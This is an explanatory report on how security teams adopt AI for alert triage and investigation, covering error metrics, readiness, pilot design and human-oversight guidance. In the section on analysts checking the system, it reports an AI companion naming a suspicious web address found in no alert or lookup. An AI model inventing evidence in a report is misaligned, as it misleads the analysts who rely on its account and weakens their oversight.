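# Readiness, pilots and human oversight for AI in cyber defence: do they reduce incidents?

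## How security teams use AI and which safeguards they are advised to adopt

Artificial intelligence (AI) in cyber defence means using machine learning, language models and AI agents to detect attacks on computer systems, investigate them and limit the damage. Most of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Empowering Defenders* (2026), a white paper by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy KPMG, reports that 77% of surveyed organisations use AI somewhere in their cybersecurity, and that use is more common among large companies than among small firms, governments and charities.

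Security agencies, standards bodies and consultants give security teams broadly similar advice on adopting AI. They recommend that an organisation first check its readiness, meaning whether it has the data, system connections, skills and lines of authority that the AI needs. It should then run a pilot, a limited trial with success criteria set in advance, release the system in stages, keep measuring its performance, and keep people in charge of actions with serious consequences. Researchers have some evidence that AI makes security analysts faster or more accurate, but very little evidence that these practices reduce the number or cost of harmful attacks.

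### From alert to closed case

Suppose an accounts clerk in Lisbon, who normally signs in on weekdays from one laptop, appears to sign in from Singapore at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, with the correct password but on a device new to the company.

The sign-in adds a line to a log, which goes to the company's security information and event management system (SIEM), where the SOC gathers logs from many sources. A machine-learning detector compares the new line with the clerk's past behaviour and scores how unusual it is, a technique called user and entity behaviour analytics. If the score passes a threshold the SOC has chosen, the detector raises an alert, an automatic notice that some activity may be malicious. A fixed rule can also raise an alert, for instance when two sign-ins are too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. According to the World Economic Forum, 40% of organisations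 use AI to analyse user behaviour, 46% to spot intrusions and anomalies, and 52% to detect phishing, the fraudulent messages that attackers often use to steal passwords.

The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. Many have innocent explanations. The clerk may be on holiday, or may be using a private network service that routes traffic through Singapore. Software can rank the alerts, merge duplicates and dismiss some outright. In a case study it gave the Forum, the bank Standard Chartered describes a system that ranks and merges alerts before an analyst sees them, and closes repetitive low-risk cases by itself within set limits. Even closing an alert can do harm, because if the Singapore sign-in is an attack and the software dismisses it, nobody will investigate it.

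An alert that passes triage becomes part of a case, a group of related alerts that an analyst opens, investigates and closes. Some vendors call a case an "incident". Microsoft does so in its Defender products, and the Malaysian oil company PETRONAS seems to use the word the same way when it describes to the Forum agents that triage "high-volume incidents". In what follows, "incident" means only a confirmed event that harms an organisation's systems, data or operations. A SOC can close a thousand cases in a month without suffering an incident in this sense, and a tool that halves "incident resolution time" may have halved the time it takes to dismiss false alarms.

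To investigate the sign-in, the analyst has to find out whether the clerk is travelling, how the session got past any second sign-in check, and what it was used for afterwards, such as reading mail, setting up a forwarding rule or downloading the payroll. Answering each question normally means writing a query in the SIEM's own language. With a language-model assistant, the analyst still chooses what to ask but can ask it in ordinary English, and the assistant writes the query, summarises the results and suggests a next step. PETRONAS reports that such an assistant lets junior analysts contribute earlier in their careers.

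An AI agent carries out several steps with tools, so it can also choose which questions to ask. The insurer Allianz built one for a network of 350,000 endpoints (laptops, servers and other devices), which produce far more data than it could store centrally. When an alert arrives, the system generates possible explanations, works out which data would confirm or rule out each one, fetches only those data from the devices concerned, and repeats the process with what it has found. In the Lisbon case, a recent visit to a fake sign-in page from the clerk's laptop would be expected if the password had been stolen, but not if the clerk was on holiday. IBM reports that its agent system, ATOM, now handles about 95% of the daily investigations in its managed security service, while human analysts concentrate on oversight and escalation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber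 AI Profile)*, a draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some teams have gone on to experiment with several agents that coordinate and check one another.

Containment means stopping an attack from spreading. The SOC can end the suspicious session, force a new password, disable the account, cut a laptop off from the network or block the address in Singapore. A person, a fixed script or an agent can do any of these. The security company Batuta has a tool that turns an instruction such as "block port 445" into a script and requires a user's approval for sensitive operations. The oil company Aramco describes systems that trigger containment on their own. Mistakes do more harm here than in earlier stages because a wrong containment action does damage even when there was no attack. For example, if the clerk really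 is in Singapore and has to release the salaries, disabling the account stops the payroll.

Finally, the analyst records a verdict, restores any access the SOC removed and closes the case, perhaps with a summary drafted by a language model. The SOC may later use that verdict to adjust the detector, so an error in one case can affect how the next is handled. If the attack did harm, recovery follows. The Forum finds little AI in use at that stage and mostly concepts.

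### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless event that a detector marks as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious event that it marks as harmless. The following invented counts cover one month in which the company records 100,000 sign-ins, 50 of them by attackers.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sign-ins | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless sign-ins | 360 (false positives) | 99,590 | 99,950 |
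| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of malicious verdicts that are right, is 40 of 400, or 10%. Recall, the share of malicious events that the detector catches, is 40 of 50, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 99.63%, but this figure is close to useless because a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.95%. For the same reason, the "99% accuracy rate" that Aramco reports to the Forum without counts could describe a very good system or a poor one.

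Improving either precision or recall usually lowers the other. If the SOC raises the threshold so that only 100 sign-ins trigger alerts, 30 of them by real attackers, precision rises to 30% but recall drops to 60%, and the number of missed attackers doubles from 10 to 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much time the SOC's analysts have and how much damage a missed attacker would do.

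Precision also depends on how rare attacks are. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of harmless events that set off an alert, and *p* for the share of all events that are malicious. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the counts above, *r* is 0.8, *f* is 0.0036 and *p* is 0.0005, which again gives a precision of 10%. The same detector would have a precision of about 99.6% on a test set in which half the sign-ins are malicious, and about 1% in a company that suffers a tenth as many attacks. A precision figure from a laboratory or another organisation is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a SOC will get.

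Recall is hard to measure for a different reason, because calculating it requires knowing how many malicious events were missed. The table can show ten false negatives only because the example specifies which events are malicious. A working SOC learns of its misses by checking a sample of unflagged events, staging mock attacks, or discovering the damage later. The same measures and the same difficulty apply to an agent's verdict at the end of an investigation.

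### Four levels of outcome

Claims about defensive AI concern at least four things. The first is the model's accuracy, measured by precision and recall. The second is the analyst's performance, meaning how many cases a person with the tool gets right, and how quickly. The third is response time, which SOCs usually report as the mean time to resolution, from the opening of a case to its closing. The fourth is incidents or losses, meaning how often attackers do harm and what the harm costs. Organisations buy security to reduce incidents and losses, but an improvement in any of the other three may not do so.

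A more accurate model does not necessarily improve analysts' work. Analysts who distrust it will recheck everything and save no time, while those who trust it too much will accept its verdicts without enough independent checking, a problem known as automation bias. The model may also be best at detecting attacks that the analysts would have caught anyway.

Better analysts may barely shorten the response time. Suppose the Lisbon case takes four hours from opening to closing. The investigation takes 20 minutes, and the rest is spent waiting for a free analyst, for the clerk to answer the telephone and for a manager to approve the lockout. An assistant that halves the investigation time would save ten minutes out of 240, about 4%.

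The inference from faster response to fewer incidents is the weakest step, partly because the mean response time can fall without real attacks being contained any sooner. If each of the 400 alerts in the table becomes a case, and the 360 harmless ones take 30 minutes each and the 40 real ones five hours each, the mean is 57 minutes. If an AI system then cuts the harmless cases to six minutes but the real ones still take five hours, the mean drops to about 35 minutes, a fall of 38%. PETRONAS reports a 30–40% reduction in response and resolution times, but without a breakdown by type of case, a reader cannot tell whether it was of this kind. In the example, the change frees 144 hours of analysts' time, which could go to the real attacks, but the mean doesn't measure whether it does. The mean also leaves out the ten missed sign-ins. If the detector began to catch them, they would add ten long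 cases and raise the mean, although the company would be safer.

Faster response also helps only if the team contains the attack before the attacker finishes. If a thief needs 20 minutes to copy the payroll, a SOC that cuts its containment time from four hours to two still loses the same data.

Incidents are the right thing to measure, but they are hard to measure well because any one organisation has few of them. If a company has two a year on average, and they occur independently, it will have one or none in about 41% of years by chance alone. Such a year after the company buys an AI system therefore does not prove that the system reduced incidents. The other three levels are attractive to measure because they produce large numbers every week.

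### The recommended safeguards and their status

The fullest statement of the advice on defensive AI is the white paper from the World Economic Forum and KPMG, published on 4 May 2026. It sets out a path of four steps for executives and chief information security officers:

- **Align.** Tie the project to a business priority, win the support of senior management, and ask whether ordinary automation would do the job at lower cost and risk.
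- **Ready.** Check that security procedures are documented and repeatable, that the data are complete and the AI can connect to existing tools, and that staff have the skills and somebody has the authority to oversee it.
- **Validate.** Run a pilot with milestones, success criteria, a fall-back plan and set points at which to continue or stop.
- **Scale and sustain.** Expand in phases, give the system an owner, and watch for drift, a change in performance over time as attacks, systems or the model change.

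The Forum also warns against over-reliance, and advises teams to rehearse AI failures and to keep security operations working when the AI is down.

This advice is sensible, but it rests on professional judgement. The Forum drew on workshops with 105 people from 84 organisations and on 20 case studies that its partners, several of which sell security products or advice, submitted about their own projects. Nobody compared organisations that followed the four steps with those that skipped them.

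On human control the Forum is more specific. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy, which the table applies to the sign-in from Singapore.

| Level | Division of work | In the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | The AI organises information; a person works out the response | The AI summarises the clerk's recent sign-ins |
| Recommend | The AI proposes an action; a person must approve it first | The AI proposes to disable the account, and an analyst confirms |
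| Execute (overridable) | The AI takes reversible actions; a person watches and can undo them | The AI ends the session, and the analyst can let the clerk back in |
| Execute (independent) | The AI acts with no person involved in real time; audits or a supervising AI agent provide the check | The AI disables the account, and a second agent checks this against policy |

The Forum labels both "Recommend" and "Execute (overridable)" as "human-in-the-loop", so a company that promises a human in the loop might mean either. The shared label hides the most important distinction in the table, which is whether a person must approve an action before it takes effect, as under "Recommend", or can only override it afterwards.

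In the Forum's scheme, the choice of level should depend on the risk of the action and how easily somebody can reverse it. Ending a clerk's session needs little oversight, since the clerk can sign in again, but wiping the clerk's laptop calls for human approval because it is hard to undo. Other actions are harder to place because a person can reverse them but their effects last. For example, an analyst can reconnect a factory's server with one command, but cannot recover the afternoon's production. Delay also carries a risk, because an attacker keeps working while the SOC waits for approval. The Forum acknowledges this trade-off but still prefers a slower response where the stakes are high and the consequences lasting.

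Government agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers AI agents in general and does not treat security tools separately. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to grant them broad access, and to widen their access and autonomy step by step, reducing them when something fails. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, need a person's approval beforehand. The agencies sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility,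 which is nearly the same test as the Forum's. An agent that meets an uncertain situation should stop by default and pass it to a human reviewer.

The restriction to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks probably means that organisations should begin with such tasks and expand as results justify it, as the agencies say in their conclusion. In a SOC, that could mean summarising alerts first and disabling accounts much later. Read literally, the restriction would rule out much of what SOCs already do with agents. An agent that investigates the Lisbon sign-in needs the clerk's mail records and location history, and one that contains it needs power over accounts. A literal reading would also make the guidance's rules for high-stakes actions pointless, including the requirement for agreement between several agents and a person's approval.

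It is less clear when an agent has earned more autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope. They also caution that many current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording, only partly reflect real conditions and can miss critical security problems. An organisation that follows this advice will therefore base its decisions about autonomy on evaluations that the agencies themselves do not fully trust. To address this, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment of damage over efficiency.

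The preliminary NIST draft by Megas and colleagues, published on 16 December 2025, is more a catalogue than a procedure. It covers three areas: securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). The "Defend" area includes most of the Lisbon story, from sorting alerts and analysing user behaviour to automated lockdown and report writing. The draft links these uses to outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, and leaves organisations to keep judging whether the tools are mature enough for their needs.

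NIST had planned a fuller public draft of its *Cyber SI Profile* for 2026 and held three working sessions on it in April and May, but in mid-November the project page showed no draft later than December's and gave the status as still reviewing comments on that text. The profile covers the same subject under a new name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". In August, NIST released a separate draft on using AI to assess an organisation's progress against the Framework. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, that draft contains a similar safeguard, that qualified staff should always review AI-generated content before an organisation bases decisions on it.

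None of this advice is binding in itself. The Forum has no power to make rules, NIST describes its Framework as voluntary, and the six agencies present their guidance as general material rather than legal advice. The legal duties that the Forum mentions mostly favour speed over caution. Two European Union laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, require the organisations they cover to detect, report and mitigate incidents rapidly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does require human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Recital 55 of the text adopted in 2024 excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from one high-risk class, the safety components of critical infrastructure. The oversight duty therefore probably does not apply to most SOC tools, although a tool that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour could fall under the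 Act's separate provisions on AI at work.

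## Readiness: data, system connections, skills and authority

Two SOCs can buy the same AI system and get different results, because the system works with whatever logs, records, connections and written procedures each SOC gives it. The results also depend on staff skills and on who has authority over the system. Gaps in any of these can cause errors that look like failures of the model.

### The nightly backup

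In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), one SOC manager describes a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. Backups can resemble theft because a thief who steals a database may also encrypt it and send it out in bulk at night, when fewer people are watching. The traffic alone may not distinguish the two, but a fact about the company does, for example that it copies a certain server to a certain storage provider at 2 a.m. every night.

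Six such jobs a night would add 180 false alarms a month to the 400 alerts in the earlier example, reducing the share of alerts that are real from 10% to about 7%. A more capable model would not help if it saw only the alert, because the schedule is in neither the alert nor the model's training data. A written record would help if it listed each job's server, destination, account, hours and usual transfer size, and the model could look it up.

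If the SOC uses the record to make the model ignore every large transfer at 2 a.m., the false alarms stop, but theft at that hour also goes unnoticed. It is safer to ignore only transfers that match the record in every detail. The record also has to be current. If the IT department moves the backups to a new provider without telling anyone, the false alarms return that night. If the company gives up its old storage account and an attacker gains control of it, the model could ignore a real theft because the transfer matches the outdated record.

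### What practitioners blame

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three "red teamers", who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All 25 had used language models. In sessions that averaged 79 minutes, each participant listed possible uses on a digital whiteboard, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew a workflow for one of the uses, and then argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks that the interviewer named: invented output, bias, drift, over-reliance and data leaks.

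The researchers sorted the answers into 15 uses in six groups: security engineering, detection, investigation, response, communication and knowledge. Participants rated writing reports and summarising news about attackers as both useful and feasible. They thought using AI for investigation would have a high impact but was not yet feasible, although some organisations had gone further. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already deployed a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag logins to one account from places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in the time available.

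About half the participants blamed unreliable output on missing context rather than on the model. One engineer cited "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another described customers who had bought many security products that did not work together, were badly configured or had never been deployed. As a remedy, nearly everyone suggested retrieval, in which software looks up relevant internal documents and adds them to the model's input, but only one participant reported using it.

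Participants also feared false negatives, which they expected automation bias to cause. By contrast, earlier studies of SOCs mostly recorded complaints about false positives, which waste analysts' time. Participants rated over-reliance as the greatest of the five risks, and most wanted models to err on the side of raising an alert, which would mean more alerts about backups in the manager's SOC.

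The study recorded participants' perceptions and did not measure how often the models were wrong or why. The researchers caution that participants, who were experts in security but not in language models, may have misjudged the causes. A capable agent can also make up for some gaps in a SOC's readiness. For example, if it searched three months of logs and found the same transfer from the same server at the same hour every night, it could work out that the transfer was a backup, even if nobody had written down the schedule. It would still need the logs and permission to search them.

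### When the evidence is missing

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that varied what four language models had to work with when judging a security alert. The researchers took two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and one at a quiet time. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and asked the models whether it was malicious, benign or uncertain. Each model judged each set 100 times under two conditions.

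In the simpler condition, the model received the alert and a summary of the network logs, which listed event counts and the most frequent warnings and addresses. In the other, it followed a structured investigation, in which it first chose up to four ready-made queries, could write one of its own, and picked keywords for a search of the text logs. Software ran the searches and the model summarised the results. A final call to the same model then gave the verdict or sent the case back for one more round. In one run, the search found 286 failed logins for a single user, which the summary in the simpler condition had not included.

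| Model | Attack judged malicious, summary only | Attack judged malicious, with investigation | Quiet period judged benign, summary only | Quiet period judged benign, with investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

No model recognised the attack in any run when given only the summary. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models called it benign, but in their own figures 264 of the 400 verdicts were "uncertain", a sensible answer given so little evidence. Gemma was the dangerous model because it called everything benign. With the investigation, the models on average recognised the attack in about 93% of runs and wrongly called the quiet period malicious in only two of 400 runs. However, GPT-5-mini called every quiet run uncertain, so a person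 would have had to review them all.

The improvement is large, but it comes from one attack and one quiet period. Repeating each test 100 times shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would handle a different attack. The investigation also gave the models both more data and a procedure, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a search finds nothing. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and chose their own searches. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

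Many of these misses followed searches that returned no records. One design, which searches repeatedly and uses each result to choose the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but only 30.3% when at least one returned a record. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. Whether the searches found anything made little difference for harmless alerts.

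An empty result can mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched in the wrong place, or that nobody collected the log. Suppose the Lisbon company keeps no record of the websites its laptops visit. An agent that looks for the clerk's visit to a fake sign-in page will find nothing, whether or not the clerk was there. If the agent concludes that the visit never happened, it could miss an attack. Tsegai and colleagues did not remove any logs to test this, and they found only an association between empty searches and dismissals, but the same reasoning error would occur in both situations.

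They then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same model and the same logs, the share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent to analysts rose to 18.4%, from 8.5–14.0% in the earlier designs. The improvement required neither better data nor a better model, which complicates the practitioners' diagnosis.

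The exact percentages deserve little weight because the researchers designed the new system after studying the errors that the other designs made on the same alerts. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

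### AI companions inside two working SOCs

In two other projects, analysts used such tools on real cases. Doctoral students in both projects joined a SOC, did the analysts' work, and built AI tools to fit it.

The first SOC belongs to a large American university and employs mostly students. To close a typical case, an analyst looks up a suspicious outside address, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, finds which device was using that internal address at the time, and looks up the device's owner. These steps use separate systems, so the analyst copies each result into the next system by hand. This is slow and can lead to mistakes. For example, internal addresses pass from one device to another, so a search for the wrong hour can point to the wrong person's laptop.

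The students built a companion that does these lookups and drafts the report. In an early test described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked eight cases both by hand and with the companion. The total time was 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the companion. The saving was 56% on the four cases they had already worked by hand, but only 4% on the four they worked with the companion first, so familiarity with a case made a large difference.

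*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that once other analysts could use the companion, six of them used it on 108 cases between late April and the end of July 2026. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. Analysts reused some or all of its draft in 91% of cases, but they kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They deleted the recommended action in the other 34 cases and filed those reports with no action.

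Some of these disagreements came from local knowledge that nobody had recorded. The companion marked 40 cases as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Its use is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices, but the companion had no source for this fact. As with the backups, the missing record meant extra work for the analysts. The analysts may also have been too relaxed, since an attacker could use the same service and nobody independently checked their verdicts.

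In 12 cases the companion's tools did not return details of the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst supplied them manually.

Analysts tried the companion on only three cases in the first four weeks, and they did not trust its written account of the lookups even when it was correct. Their own reports always included screenshots, so the researchers made the software capture a picture of each page it consulted. Over the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the companion on about 48% of the SOC's cases. A screenshot is convincing because it comes from the original source and a text-only model cannot invent it. It shows what a lookup returned, but not whether that lookup was the right one to make.

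The analysts also rewrote the companion's standing instructions to match their routines and preferred layouts. Banstola and colleagues compared the drafts with the final reports using a text-similarity score, on which even a report written from scratch gets about 50%. The median was 98% with the analysts' instructions and 70% with the original ones. A draft in the right layout needs less editing whether or not its verdict is better, so the score measures acceptance rather than accuracy. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 cases and chose which ones to give the companion.

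The second SOC belongs to a multinational company. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months there working with 18 participants. The SOC's security vendor offered an AI tool for writing log queries, but the vendor was not allowed to see some of the company's logs, and the tool mostly produced queries like those in its public documentation. The first version of the researchers' own tool had a similar weakness. It relied largely on examples from the vendor's website and filled queries with generic or invented values, and analysts complained that it disrupted their work.

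To improve the tool, the researchers needed examples of the queries that analysts used in real investigations and the steps around them. The analysts had not written most of this down. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, an earlier paper on the same SOC by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, reports that they were willing to do so but did not prioritize it until the SOC director required it. The researchers also added a box where analysts could paste the logs for their current case. Analysts used the revised tool more often and found it less disruptive.

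A second tool was meant to find computers that left gaps in the logs because their monitoring software had stopped reporting. It would then look up the computers' owners, whose records the company kept in several databases, and draft emails to them. The tool needed access to internal systems to work automatically, but the company's AI governance team had approved access only to resources on the server that hosted the model. The researchers did not get further approval, so analysts had to supply the data by hand, which made the tool much less useful.

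A month after Hahn and colleagues left, two of the three analysts they contacted said some of their tools were still in use. One new recruit regularly began investigations with another tool, which drafts an account of an alert's root cause. The researchers did not run a controlled test of whether any of the tools made analysts more accurate.

### People who can check the system and people who can stop it

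A SOC may have good data and still act on a wrong answer because nobody on the shift notices the mistake. In one university case, the companion named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or in any of its lookups. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. A less experienced analyst might have copied it into the report. To reduce that risk, the researchers had offered the companion only to analysts the SOC managers judged more experienced.

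This is a problem for organisations that buy AI to make up for a shortage of skilled staff. Some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others expected AI to help beginners most. Beginners may benefit from a draft, but somebody else then has to check it, which takes time. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from cybersecurity forums. Posters reported real gains in efficiency, but unreliable output and the work of verifying it limited how much autonomy they would give the tools. Analysts' skills can also decline if they stop investigating by hand.

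Authority matters most when the system can act, because a mistake can keep doing harm until someone with the power to stop the system does so. Imagine that an agent misreads a change in the company's network and begins to lock out 40 employees an hour at 3 a.m. The analyst on duty sees the mistake after ten minutes. If she is allowed to switch the agent off and knows how, it will have locked out about seven people, compared with 120 if she has to wait until 6 a.m. for a manager to answer the telephone.

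One security chief in the interview study asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a proposal for managers, includes such questions in a scorecard. Under organisational readiness, the scorecard covers who owns each role, how staff are trained, how problems reach a decision-maker, and how mature the organisation's process for testing and releasing software is.

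### Whether readiness predicts results

No published study appears to have scored SOCs' readiness before they adopted AI and then tracked the AI's accuracy or the number of later incidents. Thurner and colleagues list identifying readiness factors as future research. Insurers have compared companies' general security controls with their later claims, but this doesn't measure readiness for AI.

The closest result concerns the readiness of AI agents rather than organisations. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) tests an index that combines an agent's scores on behavioural tests with measures of context, compliance and governance. On agent configurations set aside for testing, the index separated good outcomes from bad ones with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The behavioural tests alone scored 0.80. This suggests that a deployment's readiness depends on more than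 the model's ability, but it does not show that a SOC with a high readiness score misses fewer attacks.

A single readiness score for a whole organisation might not be much use. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), which is about public services, argues that an organisation can be "AI ready" in general and still lack the data links or training that a particular system needs. The same is probably true of a SOC. Its email records may be good enough for an AI system that detects phishing, while its laptop logs are too patchy for an agent that investigates stolen passwords.

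There is reasonably good evidence that data and local knowledge affect accuracy. The mechanism is clear, practitioners describe it from experience, and the Oslo models did far better when they could look further into the logs. The evidence on connections and written procedures comes mainly from two SOCs and is more about whether analysts used the tools than whether the tools were right. The case for giving a named person the power to stop the system rests on strong reasoning, and the measure requires few resources.

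A SOC could measure how much each resource contributes to an agent's accuracy by running the same agent several times on old cases whose answers the SOC already knows. Each run would withhold something different, such as the asset records, one source of logs or the written procedures, and the SOC would record the change in missed attacks and false alarms. Comparing well-prepared SOCs with badly prepared ones would not settle whether preparation makes the difference, because the well-prepared ones probably also have more money and better analysts, and might suffer fewer incidents without any AI.

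## Pilots: what a trial before deployment can and cannot show

Even a well-prepared organisation does not know how an AI system will perform on its own alerts. A pilot is meant to show this before the system's mistakes can do much harm. The World Economic Forum's advice on pilots covers planning but includes little on the harder task of measuring whether the AI works.

### Running a pilot

Suppose the company in Lisbon wants to try an agent that investigates unusual sign-ins. Its detector raises 400 alerts a month, 40 of them for real attacks. Before anyone sees results, the company should write down what would count as success and what would end the trial. It might require that analysts close alerts for real attacks at least 20% faster with the agent, without missing more attacks, and stop the trial if the agent proposes to lock out more than five legitimate users in a week. Setting these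 criteria early matters because a pilot produces many numbers, and some may look good by luck. If a company checks ten unrelated measures of a useless tool at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change.

The company also needs a baseline, a record of how the SOC performs without the AI. The university SOC where Banstola and colleagues tested their AI companion had no record of when analysts started a case by hand, so the researchers compared measured times with the companion to the analysts' estimates of manual times. One analyst's median with the companion was 7.6 minutes, against an estimated 15 for a usual case by hand. Another's was 20.6 minutes, which by that analyst's estimates was normal for a complex case by hand but far longer than the 8 minutes a routine one took. The measured times included interruptions,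 so the companion may have saved more time than the comparison shows. The researchers' overall figure, a saving of 30–50%, is based partly on interviews with the analysts.

The next step is to replay old cases whose answers the SOC already knows. This is inexpensive and safe, but the agent must see only what an analyst could have seen at the time. If it looks up the Singapore address in a reputation database today, the database may list the address as malicious because of the attack in the test. Old cases also leave out attacks that the SOC never noticed, so the agent's recall is probably higher on them than on all attacks.

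If analysts take part in the replay, each should work a given case only once. In the eight-case test of the companion by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, whichever method came second looked faster because the case was already familiar. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. The four cases they first worked by hand took an average of 15 minutes 54 seconds, and the four they first worked with the companion took an average of 9 minutes 59 seconds, 37% less. However, these were different cases, and there were only four of each.

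In shadow mode, the agent assesses live alerts, and the company records the agent's verdicts without acting on them. Analysts work the same alerts as usual, without seeing the agent's conclusions, which could influence their own. When the verdicts differ, a senior analyst who does not know which one came from the agent decides which is right. The senior analyst should also check some cases where the verdicts agree, because both may be wrong. Shadow mode tests the agent on current attacks and on the SOC's real, untidy data, but it cannot show whether analysts would work better with the agent's help or what would happen if the agent acted. For example, if the agent only records that it would have disabled a clerk's account, nobody finds out that this would have stopped the payroll.

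To measure the effect on analysts, the company needs a comparison group of similar cases that analysts handle without the agent during the same weeks. The best way to make the two groups similar is to assign cases at random, for example by tossing a coin for each alert. A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because a quiet month, a new colleague or a better detection rule can also shorten the time cases take. If cases are assigned alert by alert, however, an analyst who learns a useful query from the agent may also use it on cases in the comparison group, which would hide part of the benefit. The company could assign whole shifts instead, but it would then have fewer units to compare.

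Finally, the company compares the results with its written criteria and decides whether to expand the system, extend the trial or stop. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* proposes that an engineering review board approve each promotion of an AI tool and that its queries run with read-only access. The approval should cover only what the pilot tested. Good results from an agent that could only read logs do not show that it can safely disable accounts, and they may not hold after the vendor replaces the underlying model.

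### How a pilot can mislead

The PETRONAS pilot that the World Economic Forum describes lasted six months. The company chose tasks for the AI by how much of the analysts' time they took, how often they recurred, and how consistent and relevant to risk they were. It collected feedback from analysts, adjusted their workflows, and expanded the system step by step as performance figures came in. Response and resolution times fell by 30–40% within three months, and the time new analysts needed to get up to speed improved by 50%.

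This seems a sensible way to introduce a tool, but it is weak evidence of what the tool achieved. PETRONAS reports no control group, so the changes in workflow, the analysts' growing experience or a different mix of cases could account for some of the improvement. Frequent, consistent tasks are a good place to start, but the AI will probably do worse on the rest. If the chosen tasks take 40% of analysts' time and the AI cuts that time by 35%, the total workload falls by only 14%. The Forum's advice to select pilots that bring "fast, tangible benefits" makes this problem worse, because a pilot on the easiest tasks gives the least evidence about the others.

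Volunteers can distort a result in a similar way. Analysts who choose to try a new tool are often the ones who like it or learn it quickly, and they may save it for cases that suit it, as the university analysts were free to do. Novelty can make a tool look better or worse than it is, since people may take extra care with it or work slowly while they learn it. A longer trial helps, as long as the SOC keeps some cases for manual work. Towards the end of the university trial, one analyst reported no longer working any cases without the companion, which would have made a fair comparison difficult.

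A pilot's accuracy figure can depend on who does the scoring, because some alerts have no clear right answer. Banstola and colleagues found seven cases that the companion called malicious and the analyst closed as benign. If the analysts' verdicts count as the truth, the companion made seven errors. On review, the researchers considered only one a clear error, in which the companion had mistaken an example in the alert's reference material for evidence from the computer under investigation. They thought the other six could go either way. In four of those, traffic from a large cloud provider matched an attack pattern, but the firewall had already blocked it. The companion gave more weight to the pattern, and the analyst to the block. A pilot needs a rule for scoring such cases before it starts.

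The university researchers also changed the companion during the trial, including its underlying model. This made sense because they were trying to develop a useful tool, but it means the 108 cases do not measure any single version. A company that has to repair its agent halfway through a pilot should restart its count of cases.

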